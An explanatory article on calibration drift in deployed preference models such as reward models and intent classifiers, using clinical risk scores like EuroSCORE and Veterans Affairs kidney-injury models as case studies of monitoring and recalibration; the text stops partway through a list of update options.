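# Monitoring and Recalibrating Learned Preference Models After Deployment

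## Calibration, drift and what a preference model predicts

A learned preference model is trained on data about people's choices and judgements to predict what they want, approve of or intend. AI companies use such models to train assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, to screen requests for harmful content, and to decide how much effort a question deserves. Many of the models output a probability, or a score that converts into one. The probability can be right at release and wrong a year later because the model is serving different users, the same users want different things, or the assistant whose answers the model judges has changed. Monitoring a deployed model means comparing its predictions with what people turn out to want. Recalibrating it means adjusting its output probabilities with one or two parameters, without changing the rest of the model.

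Medicine has had this problem for longer. A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Medical statisticians have spent decades measuring how such estimates go wrong, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

### Three models and their outputs

The Pooled Cohort Equations are a clinical risk model introduced in the United States in 2013. They use a patient's age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol to estimate the probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying rule that doctors recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the estimated risk is 7.5% or higher.

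An intent classifier similarly estimates, from a user's message, the probability that the user wants a certain kind of thing, such as help with something harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes an experiment that put one such classifier, Jev, in front of a small language model. The system let a message through if Jev put the probability of harm below 0.3 and blocked it at 0.9 or above. In between, the language model wrote an answer, and the system released it only if Jev scored the answer below 0.5.

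Some classifiers output a label without a number. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes one that writes a sentence about what the user is trying to achieve, then labels the request harmful or safe. Companies also use classifiers for more than blocking. Anthropic scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal ideation or self-harm and shows a banner with sources of human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that, at the model's launch in 2025, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based partly on the user's explicit intent.

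A reward model scores an assistant's response to a prompt, and a higher score should mean that people like the response better. Developers use reward models to train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) examines a reward model that judges summaries. That model was trained on texts, each paired with two summaries and a record of which one people preferred.

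Many reward models turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response people chose, which here is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, a single score has no meaning as a probability, a point that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes about reward models in general. Anyone who wants to block or release a response based on one score must first convert that score into a probability.

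*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) calls a model calibrated on pairs of responses if people choose the first response in 73% of the comparisons where the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and likewise for every other probability. The remaining 27% of choices may come from a minority who prefer the other response, not from noise. Calibrated probabilities would therefore let developers distinguish questions on which people agree from those on which they disagree.

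### Ranking well and predicting well

A model can put everyone in the right order and still give each of them the wrong number. Statisticians therefore keep two properties apart.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For a model that predicts heart attacks, the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or C-statistic) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a heart attack was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability turn out positive.

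Suppose 5,000 patients fall into five groups of 1,000, with true risks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12%, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or higher. With an accurate model, they treat only the last group. A second model doubles every prediction, to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24%. It ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC is the same, but three groups are now above the threshold and doctors treat 3,000 people instead of 1,000. The table adds a third model, which gives everyone the average risk of 6.4%.

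| | Accurate model | Every risk doubled | Everyone given 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0587 | 0.0640 | 0.0599 |
| Patients treated at 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 4.4 | −8.9 | 0 |

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its probabilities. Here 320 people have the event and the doubled model predicted 640. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

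Expected calibration error (ECE) needs bins. Sort the predictions into ranges, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each range, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in b − observed frequency in b|.

LeVine and colleagues apply the same method to reward models. They treat the higher of the two preference probabilities as the model's confidence and compare it with how often the model picked the response people chose.

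The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), on models that score steps of reasoning, warns that a model can get a perfect ECE of zero by predicting the average for every case, as the last column of the table also shows. By contrast, the Brier score usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration, because a person with a 12% risk either has the event or does not. A Brier score of 0.06 is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison on the same data.

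Net benefit is a measure from decision analysis that weighs necessary treatments against unnecessary ones. A treatment threshold of 10% implies that doctors will accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so net benefit subtracts a ninth of a necessary treatment for each unnecessary one. The doubled model's net benefit is below zero, which is worse than treating nobody. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that miscalibration at the threshold can make a model harmful. They also note that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients stays the same, even though no patient would then qualify for advanced surgery.

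One number cannot tell whether predictions are too high across the board or merely too spread out. For that, statisticians regress the outcomes on the model's own log-odds:

logit(P(event)) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here p is the model's prediction. The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with people at high risk scored too high and people at low risk scored too low. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. The constant a is the calibration intercept, which is ideally 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. Conventions for estimating a differ. Van Calster and colleagues fix b at 1, while *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates a and b together. In the doubled example,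 the slope is 0.93 and the intercept is about −0.79 by the first method and −0.91 by the second, so the error from doubling small risks is almost entirely in the intercept.

The regression suits reward models well because, under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that people prefer A equal the score gap, so the slope b is the factor by which every gap should be multiplied. If b is 0.5, a gap of 2 should give a probability of 73%, rather than the 88% the formula gives without correction. The intercept is less useful when each pair is counted in both orders, A against B and B against A. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes its calibration measures this way. The two predictions for a pair then add up to 1, as do the two outcomes, so the observed-to-expected ratio is always 1 and the intercept always 0, however bad the model is. An auditor following the clinical checklist therefore could not use either measure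 to detect miscalibration.

Real models, too, can rank people about equally well but differ widely in calibration. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues applied the Pooled Cohort Equations to 6,098 American adults and followed them for a median of ten years. Observed-to-expected ratios ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 across the four risk categories, so predicted risk was about 1.6 to 2 times the observed rate. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, introduced in 2023, had ratios from 0.81 to 1.15. Both sets of equations ranked people about equally well, with C-statistics of 0.730 for the older set and 0.727 for PREVENT. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result in British data. Two heart-risk models had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but at a threshold of 20% the well-calibrated one selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the other selected 206.

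In the American case, part of the old equations' apparent overestimate may be heart attacks that statins prevented. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* looked separately at patients who did not take statins. Among them, the old equations came close to the observed risk in most tenths of the population, while PREVENT underestimated it. Whether the old equations are miscalibrated depends on whether a doctor wants the patient's risk under present-day care or the risk if the patient never starts a statin.

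Thies and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model must pick the best of four responses. The more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest on mathematics and on following precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake in those tasks can ruin an answer that otherwise looks good. A benchmark score is therefore some evidence of calibration, but not a substitute for measuring it.

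### How predictions go out of date

Let X be a model's input (a patient's record, a user's message, a pair of responses) and Y the outcome it predicts. "Drift" refers to several kinds of change in the joint distribution of X and Y, which degrade the model's predictions in different ways.

**Case-mix shift** is a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of the outcome for any given input stays the same. A specialist hospital sees more high-risk heart patients than a general practitioner does, but two patients with the same risk factors may face the same risk in both places. Similarly, if a company that offers an AI assistant signed up a thousand schools, homework might go from 5% of requests to 40%. People comparing the same two answers would choose as before, but more of the comparisons would be about homework.

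**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, while the features typical of each outcome stay the same. Heart attacks are more common among people with chest pain at an acute cardiac centre than at a general practice, though they cause the same symptoms in both places. This shift affects an intent classifier when an organised campaign greatly increases the number of harmful requests, but they look just like last month's.

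**Conditional shift** occurs when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome. European clinics have begun to transfer fewer embryos per cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and freezing techniques have improved, so a couple with the same characteristics may now have a different chance of a birth. Similarly, users who once preferred the longer of two answers from an assistant might come to prefer the shorter one, even when the answers are the same.

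van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out what the first two changes do. (The paper uses "case-mix" for both.) Calibration concerns the probability of the outcome given the features, so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only the mix of inputs changes. Its AUC may move, because a group of similar patients is harder to rank than a varied one. Discrimination concerns the features given the outcome, so under a prevalence shift the AUC holds and calibration fails. The guarantee for case-mix shift has a catch, which is that real models are never perfectly calibrated. If a reward model's probabilities are poor on homework and good elsewhere, its average calibration gets worse when homework arrives in bulk, even though no preference has changed.

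A prevalence shift has a tidy mathematical form. By Bayes' rule,

logit(P(Y = 1 given X)) = log(likelihood ratio of X) + logit(prevalence),

and only the last term changes. Every correct log-odds moves by the same amount, so a model that was calibrated before keeps a slope of 1 and needs a new intercept. The size of the error can still surprise. Let harmful requests rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and take a message that a filter with Jev's thresholds scores at 0.25 and lets through without review. The odds of harm are now about ten times higher than the score implies, and the true probability is 77%.

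Van Amsterdam connects the two cases to the direction of cause and effect. A prognostic model predicts a later effect from causes such as age and cholesterol, and the natural change between settings is in those inputs. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it produced, and the natural change is in how common the disease is. By that reasoning, intent classifiers resemble diagnostic models, since an intention produces a message, and reward models resemble prognostic models, since a response produces a judgement. Van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models and found that AUC did vary more for prognostic models, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models.

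No such theorem guarantees either property under a conditional shift, though ranking sometimes survives. EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of death after heart surgery, kept its ability to rank patients by risk for a decade while its overestimates grew.

### When the measurement changes

An outcome can also seem to drift because the way it is recorded has changed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, include such changes in their three reasons why no model can be declared validated once and for all: patient populations vary from place to place, procedures for measuring predictors and outcomes vary too, and both populations and measurements change over time.

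Calibration can vary widely between places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death in hospital from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, but the expected range for a new cohort was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

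Delirium is an example of shifting measurement. Across 27 studies of models that predict it, investigators used ten detection methods, including formal questionnaires, ward nurses' observations and later chart reviews. Some checked once a day and others more often. The recorded incidence varied widely as a result. A model developed at a hospital that checks once a day will appear to underestimate risk at one that checks every few hours, even if the patients are identical. Better measurement does not solve the problem, because a model that learned from carelessly measured data can do worse on carefully measured data. Experts also disagree about how to label the same image. When seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on 52.

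Preferences are harder to define than a diagnosis such as pneumonia, and assistants can record them in many ways. If a reward model learned from paid raters' side-by-side comparisons and a company later checks it against clicks on a thumbs-up button, its probabilities may look wrong even though no user's taste has changed. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router on several signals, including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct, and those signals may not move together. Anyone who sees an observed-to-expected ratio fall should check whether the definition of the outcome changed before concluding that users' preferences did.

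### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Value-relevant miscalibration is miscalibration that changes what a system does in ways that matter to the people affected. Suppose patients get a drug when their predicted risk is above 10%. A model predicts 13% for a patient whose true risk is 7%, and 26% for a patient whose true risk is 20%. Both predictions are six points too high, but the first patient gets the drug unnecessarily, while the second would have received it anyway. ECE counts the two errors equally, even though only the first is value-relevant.

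Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, found the same pattern in 50,123 primary care patients. Replacing the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT cut the average predicted risk from 7.5% to 3.6%. Patients aged 70 to 75 had the largest drop, from 18.8% to 8.1%, yet many of them stayed above the 7.5% threshold for a statin. Patients in their forties dropped by less than one percentage point on average, but the few who had qualified for a statin were mostly just above the threshold, and 97.8% of them lost the recommendation. The age group with the largest average drop in predicted risk was therefore not the one that lost the largest share of its statin recommendations.

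Which errors matter also depends on the treatment threshold. When Wright and colleagues lowered it to 3%, recommendations rose by 32.7% among White patients and fell by 4.7% among Black patients, a gap that was mostly hidden at the old threshold. The 2026 American guideline changed both the equations and the thresholds, and now recommends a statin from 5% risk. In Saldivar Murphy and colleagues' cohort, the share of people with a recommendation fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%, despite the much lower risk estimates. Whoever sets a threshold can compensate for a good deal of miscalibration if they know about it.

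The choice of threshold depends on a judgement about harm, and reasonable people choose differently. Van Calster and colleagues report that, for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for advanced surgery between 5% and 40%. An error that raises a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 18% would change the decision of a surgeon who operates at 15%, but not of one who operates at 10%. Similarly, in a filter with Jev's thresholds, an error that raises a harmless message's score from 0.25 to 0.35 sends it to review, while an error that raises it from 0.55 to 0.65 has no effect.

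Some uses have no threshold. A couple considering IVF may just read their predicted chance of success, and if it is much too high, they go through a stressful treatment on false hope, regardless of what any decision rule would have recommended. Reward models raise a similar problem. During training, the policy responds to differences between scores all along the scale, so an exaggerated difference could change the assistant's behaviour without crossing any threshold an auditor could identify. How much a given amount of miscalibration changes the trained assistant is still an open question, which Thies and colleagues list as future work.

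## EuroSCORE: a surgical risk score that kept its ranking and lost its calibration

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, estimates the probability that an adult will die in hospital after a heart operation. Samer Nashef and François Roques, who began the project, collected 97 risk factors for about 20,000 patients at 128 hospitals in eight European countries, according to EuroSCORE's own history. All the data came from a few months of 1995, between September and December, as *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* reports. The team kept 17 of the factors, including age, kidney function, earlier heart surgery and the urgency of the operation. In 1999 they published a version that doctors could work out by adding up points, and in 2003 one that used the full logistic equation:

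log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Each X is a risk factor and each β is its weight. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. In the current version, EuroSCORE II, a 60-year-old man who has a planned bypass operation and none of the listed risk factors gets log-odds of −5.30, a risk of 0.5%. A previous heart operation adds 1.12 to the log-odds and raises the risk to 1.5%. If surgery became safer and every patient's odds of dying fell by the same proportion, only β₀ would need to change. At risks this low, odds and risk are nearly equal.

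Surgeons used EuroSCORE to tell patients their risk of dying and to help decide who should have an operation. Auditors used it to compare hospitals. Because hospitals that take sicker patients have more deaths, auditors relied on the ratio of observed deaths to the number the score predicted. Surgeons call this the risk-adjusted mortality ratio. They read a value below 1 as a sign of good surgery, while a statistician would suspect a bad model. Either reading could be right for a single hospital, but when a whole country's ratio is far below 1, the model is probably out of date.

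### Ten years of drift in England and Wales

Hospitals in England and Wales recorded 317,292 heart operations in a national registry between April 2001 and March 2011. Van Calster and colleagues recount that at the start of that period, 4.1% of patients died, while EuroSCORE predicted 5.6% on average. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

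Patients had become older and sicker. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and bypass operations performed alone, which carry the lowest risk, fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. Meanwhile anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, so a patient with the same risk factors was less likely to die than before. Better care may also explain why patients were older and sicker, by making surgeons more willing to operate on people they would once have turned away.

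The change to sicker patients was a case-mix shift, in the terms of the previous section, and alone it would have done little harm to calibration. Predictions would have risen by about a third, and deaths would have risen with them, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. Calibration broke because care improved, which was a conditional shift. The sicker case mix then widened the gap between predicted and true risk, because the same proportional error is larger in percentage points for sicker patients. At an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.37, patients like those of 2001 would have had a predicted risk of 5.6% and a true risk of about 2.1%, a gap of 3.5 points. For the patients of 2011 the gap was 4.8 points.

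Data on older patients provide a rough check on this account. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a complete national series of operations from 2002 to 2016.

| Age | Average prediction, first year | Deaths, first year | Average prediction, last year | Deaths, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 79 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| 80 and over | 14.2% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

Among patients over 80, predicted risk barely changed, but the ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 0.63 to 0.29. So the score could lose its calibration without much change in its inputs.

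Some of the rise in predicted risk may also come from changes in record-keeping. Van Calster and colleagues point out that using a model in practice can improve how its inputs are measured, and Nashef has conceded that a devious surgeon could upgrade a procedure on paper. If surgeons record more risk factors, predicted risk rises even if patients are no sicker, but that would not explain why fewer of them died. EuroSCORE's history attributes the fall in deaths to better measurement of risk-adjusted results, and reports that the greatest improvement came where monitoring was most robust. If so, using the score helped make it outdated. But hospitals that monitor carefully probably do other things well too, and nobody ran an experiment to isolate the effect of monitoring.

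### What a monitor would have seen

*Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* (Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that EuroSCORE had an AUC of 0.79 when its developers first published it. An alarm set for any fall below that figure would not have gone off for ten years. As with the doubled risks in the previous section, the predicted risks were the wrong size but still in roughly the right order.

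Other simple monitors would also have missed the loss of calibration. Tracking deaths alone would have shown only improvement, and tracking the average prediction alone would have suggested only that patients were getting sicker. The problem shows up in the ratio of observed to predicted deaths.

For preference models, whether this kind of error matters much depends on how the score is used. If a reward model's scores are all too high by the same amount, there is no harm, because only the differences between scores are used. The same error in an intent classifier can push harmless messages over a fixed threshold.

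### Unfair comparisons and wrong thresholds

By 2011 a surgeon with average results had a ratio of observed to expected deaths of about 0.37. A surgeon whose patients died at twice the average rate, allowing for how sick they were, would have had a ratio of 0.74 and would have seemed to lose a quarter fewer patients than expected. A surgeon's ratio would have reached 1 only if patients died at 2.7 times the average rate, with the same allowance. Anyone using unadjusted EuroSCORE to look for dangerous surgeons would therefore have missed most of them.

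Surgeons knew about the problem early. Keogh (2006), in *Logistic, additive or historical*, argued that neither version of the score was still robust enough for comparing individual surgeons, and that it was time to tighten the standard. One easy way is to divide each surgeon's ratio by the national ratio, which puts the average surgeon back at 1. This is only a partial fix, because the score overestimated risk more for some kinds of patients than for others.

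The error also mattered for individual patients. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) discusses a rule under which a hospital offers an experimental procedure only to patients whose risk from conventional surgery is above 20%. By 2010 the logistic EuroSCORE was predicting nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, so patients who scored just above 20% had, on average, a true risk nearer 10%. They would have qualified for the experimental procedure even though conventional surgery was about half as dangerous for them as the rule assumed. This is value-relevant miscalibration. When Nashef presented the new model, people in the discussion complained that the old one had already caused trouble in selecting patients for aortic valves implanted through a catheter.

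### The replacement

Nashef and colleagues built EuroSCORE II from data on 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries, collected over twelve weeks in 2010. Of these patients, 3.9% died. The old logistic equation predicted 7.57% mortality, though its AUC was still 0.79. They fitted the new equation to about three quarters of the patients and tested it on the other 5,553. It predicted 3.95% mortality in that group against an observed 4.18%, a large gain in calibration, while its AUC was only slightly higher at 0.81.

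The new score changed more than the baseline. The old score gave the same risk to a patient having one valve replaced as to a patient having two valves replaced and three bypass grafts, so the new one counts the major procedures. It also has a better measure of kidney function and four grades of urgency instead of one. Age mattered less by 2010. When age was considered alone, each year over 60 added 0.049 to the log-odds of death, down from more than 0.06 in 1995.

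Using deaths in hospital as the outcome was a compromise. Deaths within 90 days would have been a better measure, because some patients die of the operation after they leave, but hospitals could supply 90-day results for only 44% of patients. Nashef argued that a mixed standard would penalize hospitals that kept good records, since they would report more deaths than hospitals that had lost track of their patients. Developers who collect preference data face a similar choice between an outcome they can observe for nearly everyone and a better one they can observe for only some.

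The paper also suggests a simple way to recalibrate. Each hospital should multiply EuroSCORE II's predictions by its own observed-to-expected ratio before quoting a risk to a patient, and should update the ratio regularly, using at least a year's operations. A hospital with a ratio of 0.5 would then quote a 20% risk to a patient with a score of 40%. This works well enough for a large hospital, but less well for a single surgeon. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year at 2.8% mortality can expect five or six deaths, and chance alone will typically move that number by about 40% in either direction.

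### How EuroSCORE II has aged

The best evidence on the new score's stability comes from *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023), which applied the score to 103,404 Dutch operations between 2013 and 2019 and checked its performance every three months. The score overestimated mortality in every quarter, with observed-to-expected ratios from 0.50 to 0.95. Its AUC was again good, between 0.82 and 0.89.

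Unlike its predecessor's, its calibration did not deteriorate. It overestimated risk for Dutch patients throughout the period, even though planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total. The model seems never to have quite fitted the country, rather than to have drifted. The calibration slope stayed around 1, so most of the error was in the baseline and a single new constant would have removed much of it. The exact size of the error is somewhat uncertain because 36% of patients had at least one missing value, which the researchers had to fill in statistically. Doctors often left the grade of breathlessness blank, perhaps because even the lowest grade on the form implies that the patient has heart failure.

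Elsewhere, the score can predict too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found 2.4 to 3.1 times as many deaths as EuroSCORE II predicted at a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level. This is only one hospital, but it shows a flaw in correcting predictions by multiplying them by the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. A patient there with a predicted risk of 45% would get a corrected risk above 100%. Adding a constant to the log-odds avoids this.

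Some researchers have adjusted the existing score instead of waiting for a new version. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) used data from 45,016 Dutch bypass operations to adjust the score to predict death within 120 days, then tested it on 16,374 Swedish operations. Calibration improved, and the AUC barely changed, at about 0.80.

Nashef and colleagues wrote in 2012 that work had begun on EuroSCORE III, the official successor to EuroSCORE II, and that selected hospitals would supply data continuously to show when the model needed an update. Saito and colleagues write that EuroSCORE 3 "has recently been developed", but they cite no publication for it. The project's website still gives EuroSCORE II as the current calculator and describes the next version as "coming" and more accurate. EuroSCORE II's data are now 16 years old, which is older than the original EuroSCORE's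 data were (15 years) when the team collected the data for EuroSCORE II.

### Updating the equation as it runs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, went back to the registry for England and Wales to find out how the weights would have moved if someone had kept the equation up to date. They fitted EuroSCORE's risk factors to the operations of 2001–02 and then compared several ways of handling the next nine years. They could leave the equation alone, refit it from scratch every year or two, or refit it on a rolling two-year window. They also tried dynamic logistic regression, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, describe as a model that updates every weight each month. It assumes that

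β(this month) = β(last month) + δ,

where δ is a small unknown change. Before the new data arrive, last month's weights are the best guess, held a little less firmly than before because they may have moved. The model then combines that guess with the month's outcomes by Bayes' rule. One odd month barely shifts a weight, while a year of consistent evidence can shift it a good deal.

The advantage over refitting from scratch is that the old data still count, which matters most for rare conditions. The original score's risk factors include a rupture of the wall between the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack, but only two of the 22,381 patients in the EuroSCORE II data had one. An equation fitted to the EuroSCORE II data alone could not give it a sensible weight.

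The baseline β₀ fell steadily over the decade as deaths fell. The weights for urgency and for that rupture stayed fairly stable. Poor function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than the original equation assigned them, so dividing everyone's ratio by the national one is an incomplete fix. A surgeon who specialises in the aorta would still get too generous an allowance and look better than a colleague with equally good results who mostly does bypasses.

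Hickey and colleagues concluded that either dynamic models or periodic refitting is necessary. They left open how much of the benefit comes from updating β₀ alone, which later researchers studied in lung transplants.

### A new model each decade, or a moving one

Waiting a decade to update a model lets its error grow the whole time and makes the changeover abrupt. A hospital that moved from the logistic EuroSCORE to EuroSCORE II in 2012 could have seen its ratio of observed to predicted deaths jump from about 0.5 to about 1 with no change in its surgery. Collecting a new dataset is also slow. Of the 214 hospital units that registered for EuroSCORE II, 154 completed the work, and the results appeared nearly two years after the last operation.

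Continuous updating has drawbacks. Hickey and colleagues admit that dynamic regression is more complex and would take a concerted effort to introduce. Ten years later, van Dijk and colleagues found that such methods had still not reached clinical practice. Monthly updates also need prompt data. British hospitals were supposed to send their records to the central database within three months, but it took about a year.

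The more basic objection is that a model that keeps adjusting to current results cannot show whether those results are improving. The original EuroSCORE's falling ratio showed that the model was losing calibration, but Nashef and colleagues also took it as a "powerful testament" to the improvement in heart surgery. If someone had reset the baseline every month, the national ratio would have stayed near 1 whether care improved or declined. An AI company that keeps recalibrating an intent classifier to its current traffic could likewise miss a steady rise in harmful requests, because each recalibration would build the rise into the baseline.

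It would be sensible to run two copies of the score. Patients deciding about surgery need to know their current risk, so their copy should be up to date. Auditors need a fixed equation to follow a hospital over the years, and an old one is fine as long as nobody quotes its predictions to a patient. EuroSCORE's American counterpart, from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, may offer a less laborious compromise for the first copy. Van Dijk and colleagues say that its developers introduced it in 2008 and did not update it until 2018, while Saito and colleagues describe continuous recalibration against the society's registry. These accounts can both be true if the society kept the weights for ten years and adjusted the baseline in between.

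## Veterans Affairs hospital models: detecting calibration drift from outcomes

Heart surgeons could see EuroSCORE drifting because they had a national registry and a reason to study the model, which most clinical models lack. At Vanderbilt University, Sharon Davis set out to automate the checking, using records from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, describes a calibration curve that updates as outcomes come in, a detector that uses the curve to raise an alarm, and a test for choosing how much of the model to change.

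### Seven models of kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which hospital patients can develop after an operation or as a reaction to a drug. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used VA admissions from 2003 to build seven models of a patient's risk of the injury. The models used different algorithms, including logistic regression, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers then ran the models, unchanged, on admissions up to 2012.

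According to Van Calster and colleagues, the C-statistics stayed around 0.75, but every model came to overestimate risk. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Meanwhile, patients got older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and more were taking various drugs. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81. That overestimate is much milder than EuroSCORE's, whose ratio was 0.37 after a similar time, but in both cases ranking stayed steady while the overestimates grew.

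Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compares the kidney models with a second set that predicts death within 30 days of admission. In both sets, the overestimates grew for every algorithm as the event became rarer. This is expected, because no algorithm could have learned from the 2003 data that the event rate was about to fall.

The random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions, apparently for different reasons for each outcome. For kidney injury, the algorithms' calibration diverged when the associations between risk factors and the outcome changed (a conditional shift). For mortality, the random forest and neural network were less sensitive to changes in case mix.

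A case-mix shift only hurts a model that is already wrong about some patients, so the second result suggests that the regressions had more hidden errors. An ordinary logistic regression gives each risk factor a straight-line effect on the log-odds. If the risk of death climbs faster after the age of 80, the line will be wrong there, and the error starts to matter when more 85-year-olds arrive. A random forest can fit that curve. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the regressions drifted about as little as the random forest on mortality, even though it also assumed straight-line effects. It had an L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights towards zero during training, so perhaps it drifted less than the other regressions just because its weights were less extreme.

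### Does the choice of algorithm protect a model?

The advantage neural networks showed in the VA study probably doesn't hold generally, so reward models and intent classifiers, which are mostly neural networks, may not benefit from it. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review of medical forecasting, describes a contrary result from a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees (another method that combines many decision trees) had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A deep neural network underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to return.

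The two findings may be compatible. A falling event rate mostly affects the intercept, and Iwagami's figures are slopes, so an algorithm could do well on one and badly on the other. Some of the review's other evidence is harder to use. The review attributes a random forest's slope of 1.412 in a different study to overfitting, but overfitting usually pushes the slope below 1.

A random forest can also become badly miscalibrated at another hospital. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) tested one that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At a second centre, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but its predictions were far too extreme (calibration slope 0.304) and too high on average (observed-to-expected ratio 0.613).

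Davis concludes in a thesis that regression models need more frequent checks than machine learning models. Given the conflicting results elsewhere, it would be safer to check both equally often and use the measurements to decide whether one needs checking more often.

### Choosing the smallest update that works

Refitting a drifted model on recent data means estimating every weight again from what may be a small batch of patients, and the new model can overfit that batch. Correcting only the intercept requires estimating one number. The closed testing procedure, which a later section describes for lung transplants, selects among such options by accounting for how many parameters each one estimates. It doesn't work well for a random forest, which has no meaningful count of parameters.

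Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, designed a test that works with any algorithm. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect recent admissions with known outcomes.
2. List the possible updates from simplest to most complex. One can leave the model alone, correct its intercept, correct the intercept and slope, adjust the predictions with a more flexible curve, or refit everything.
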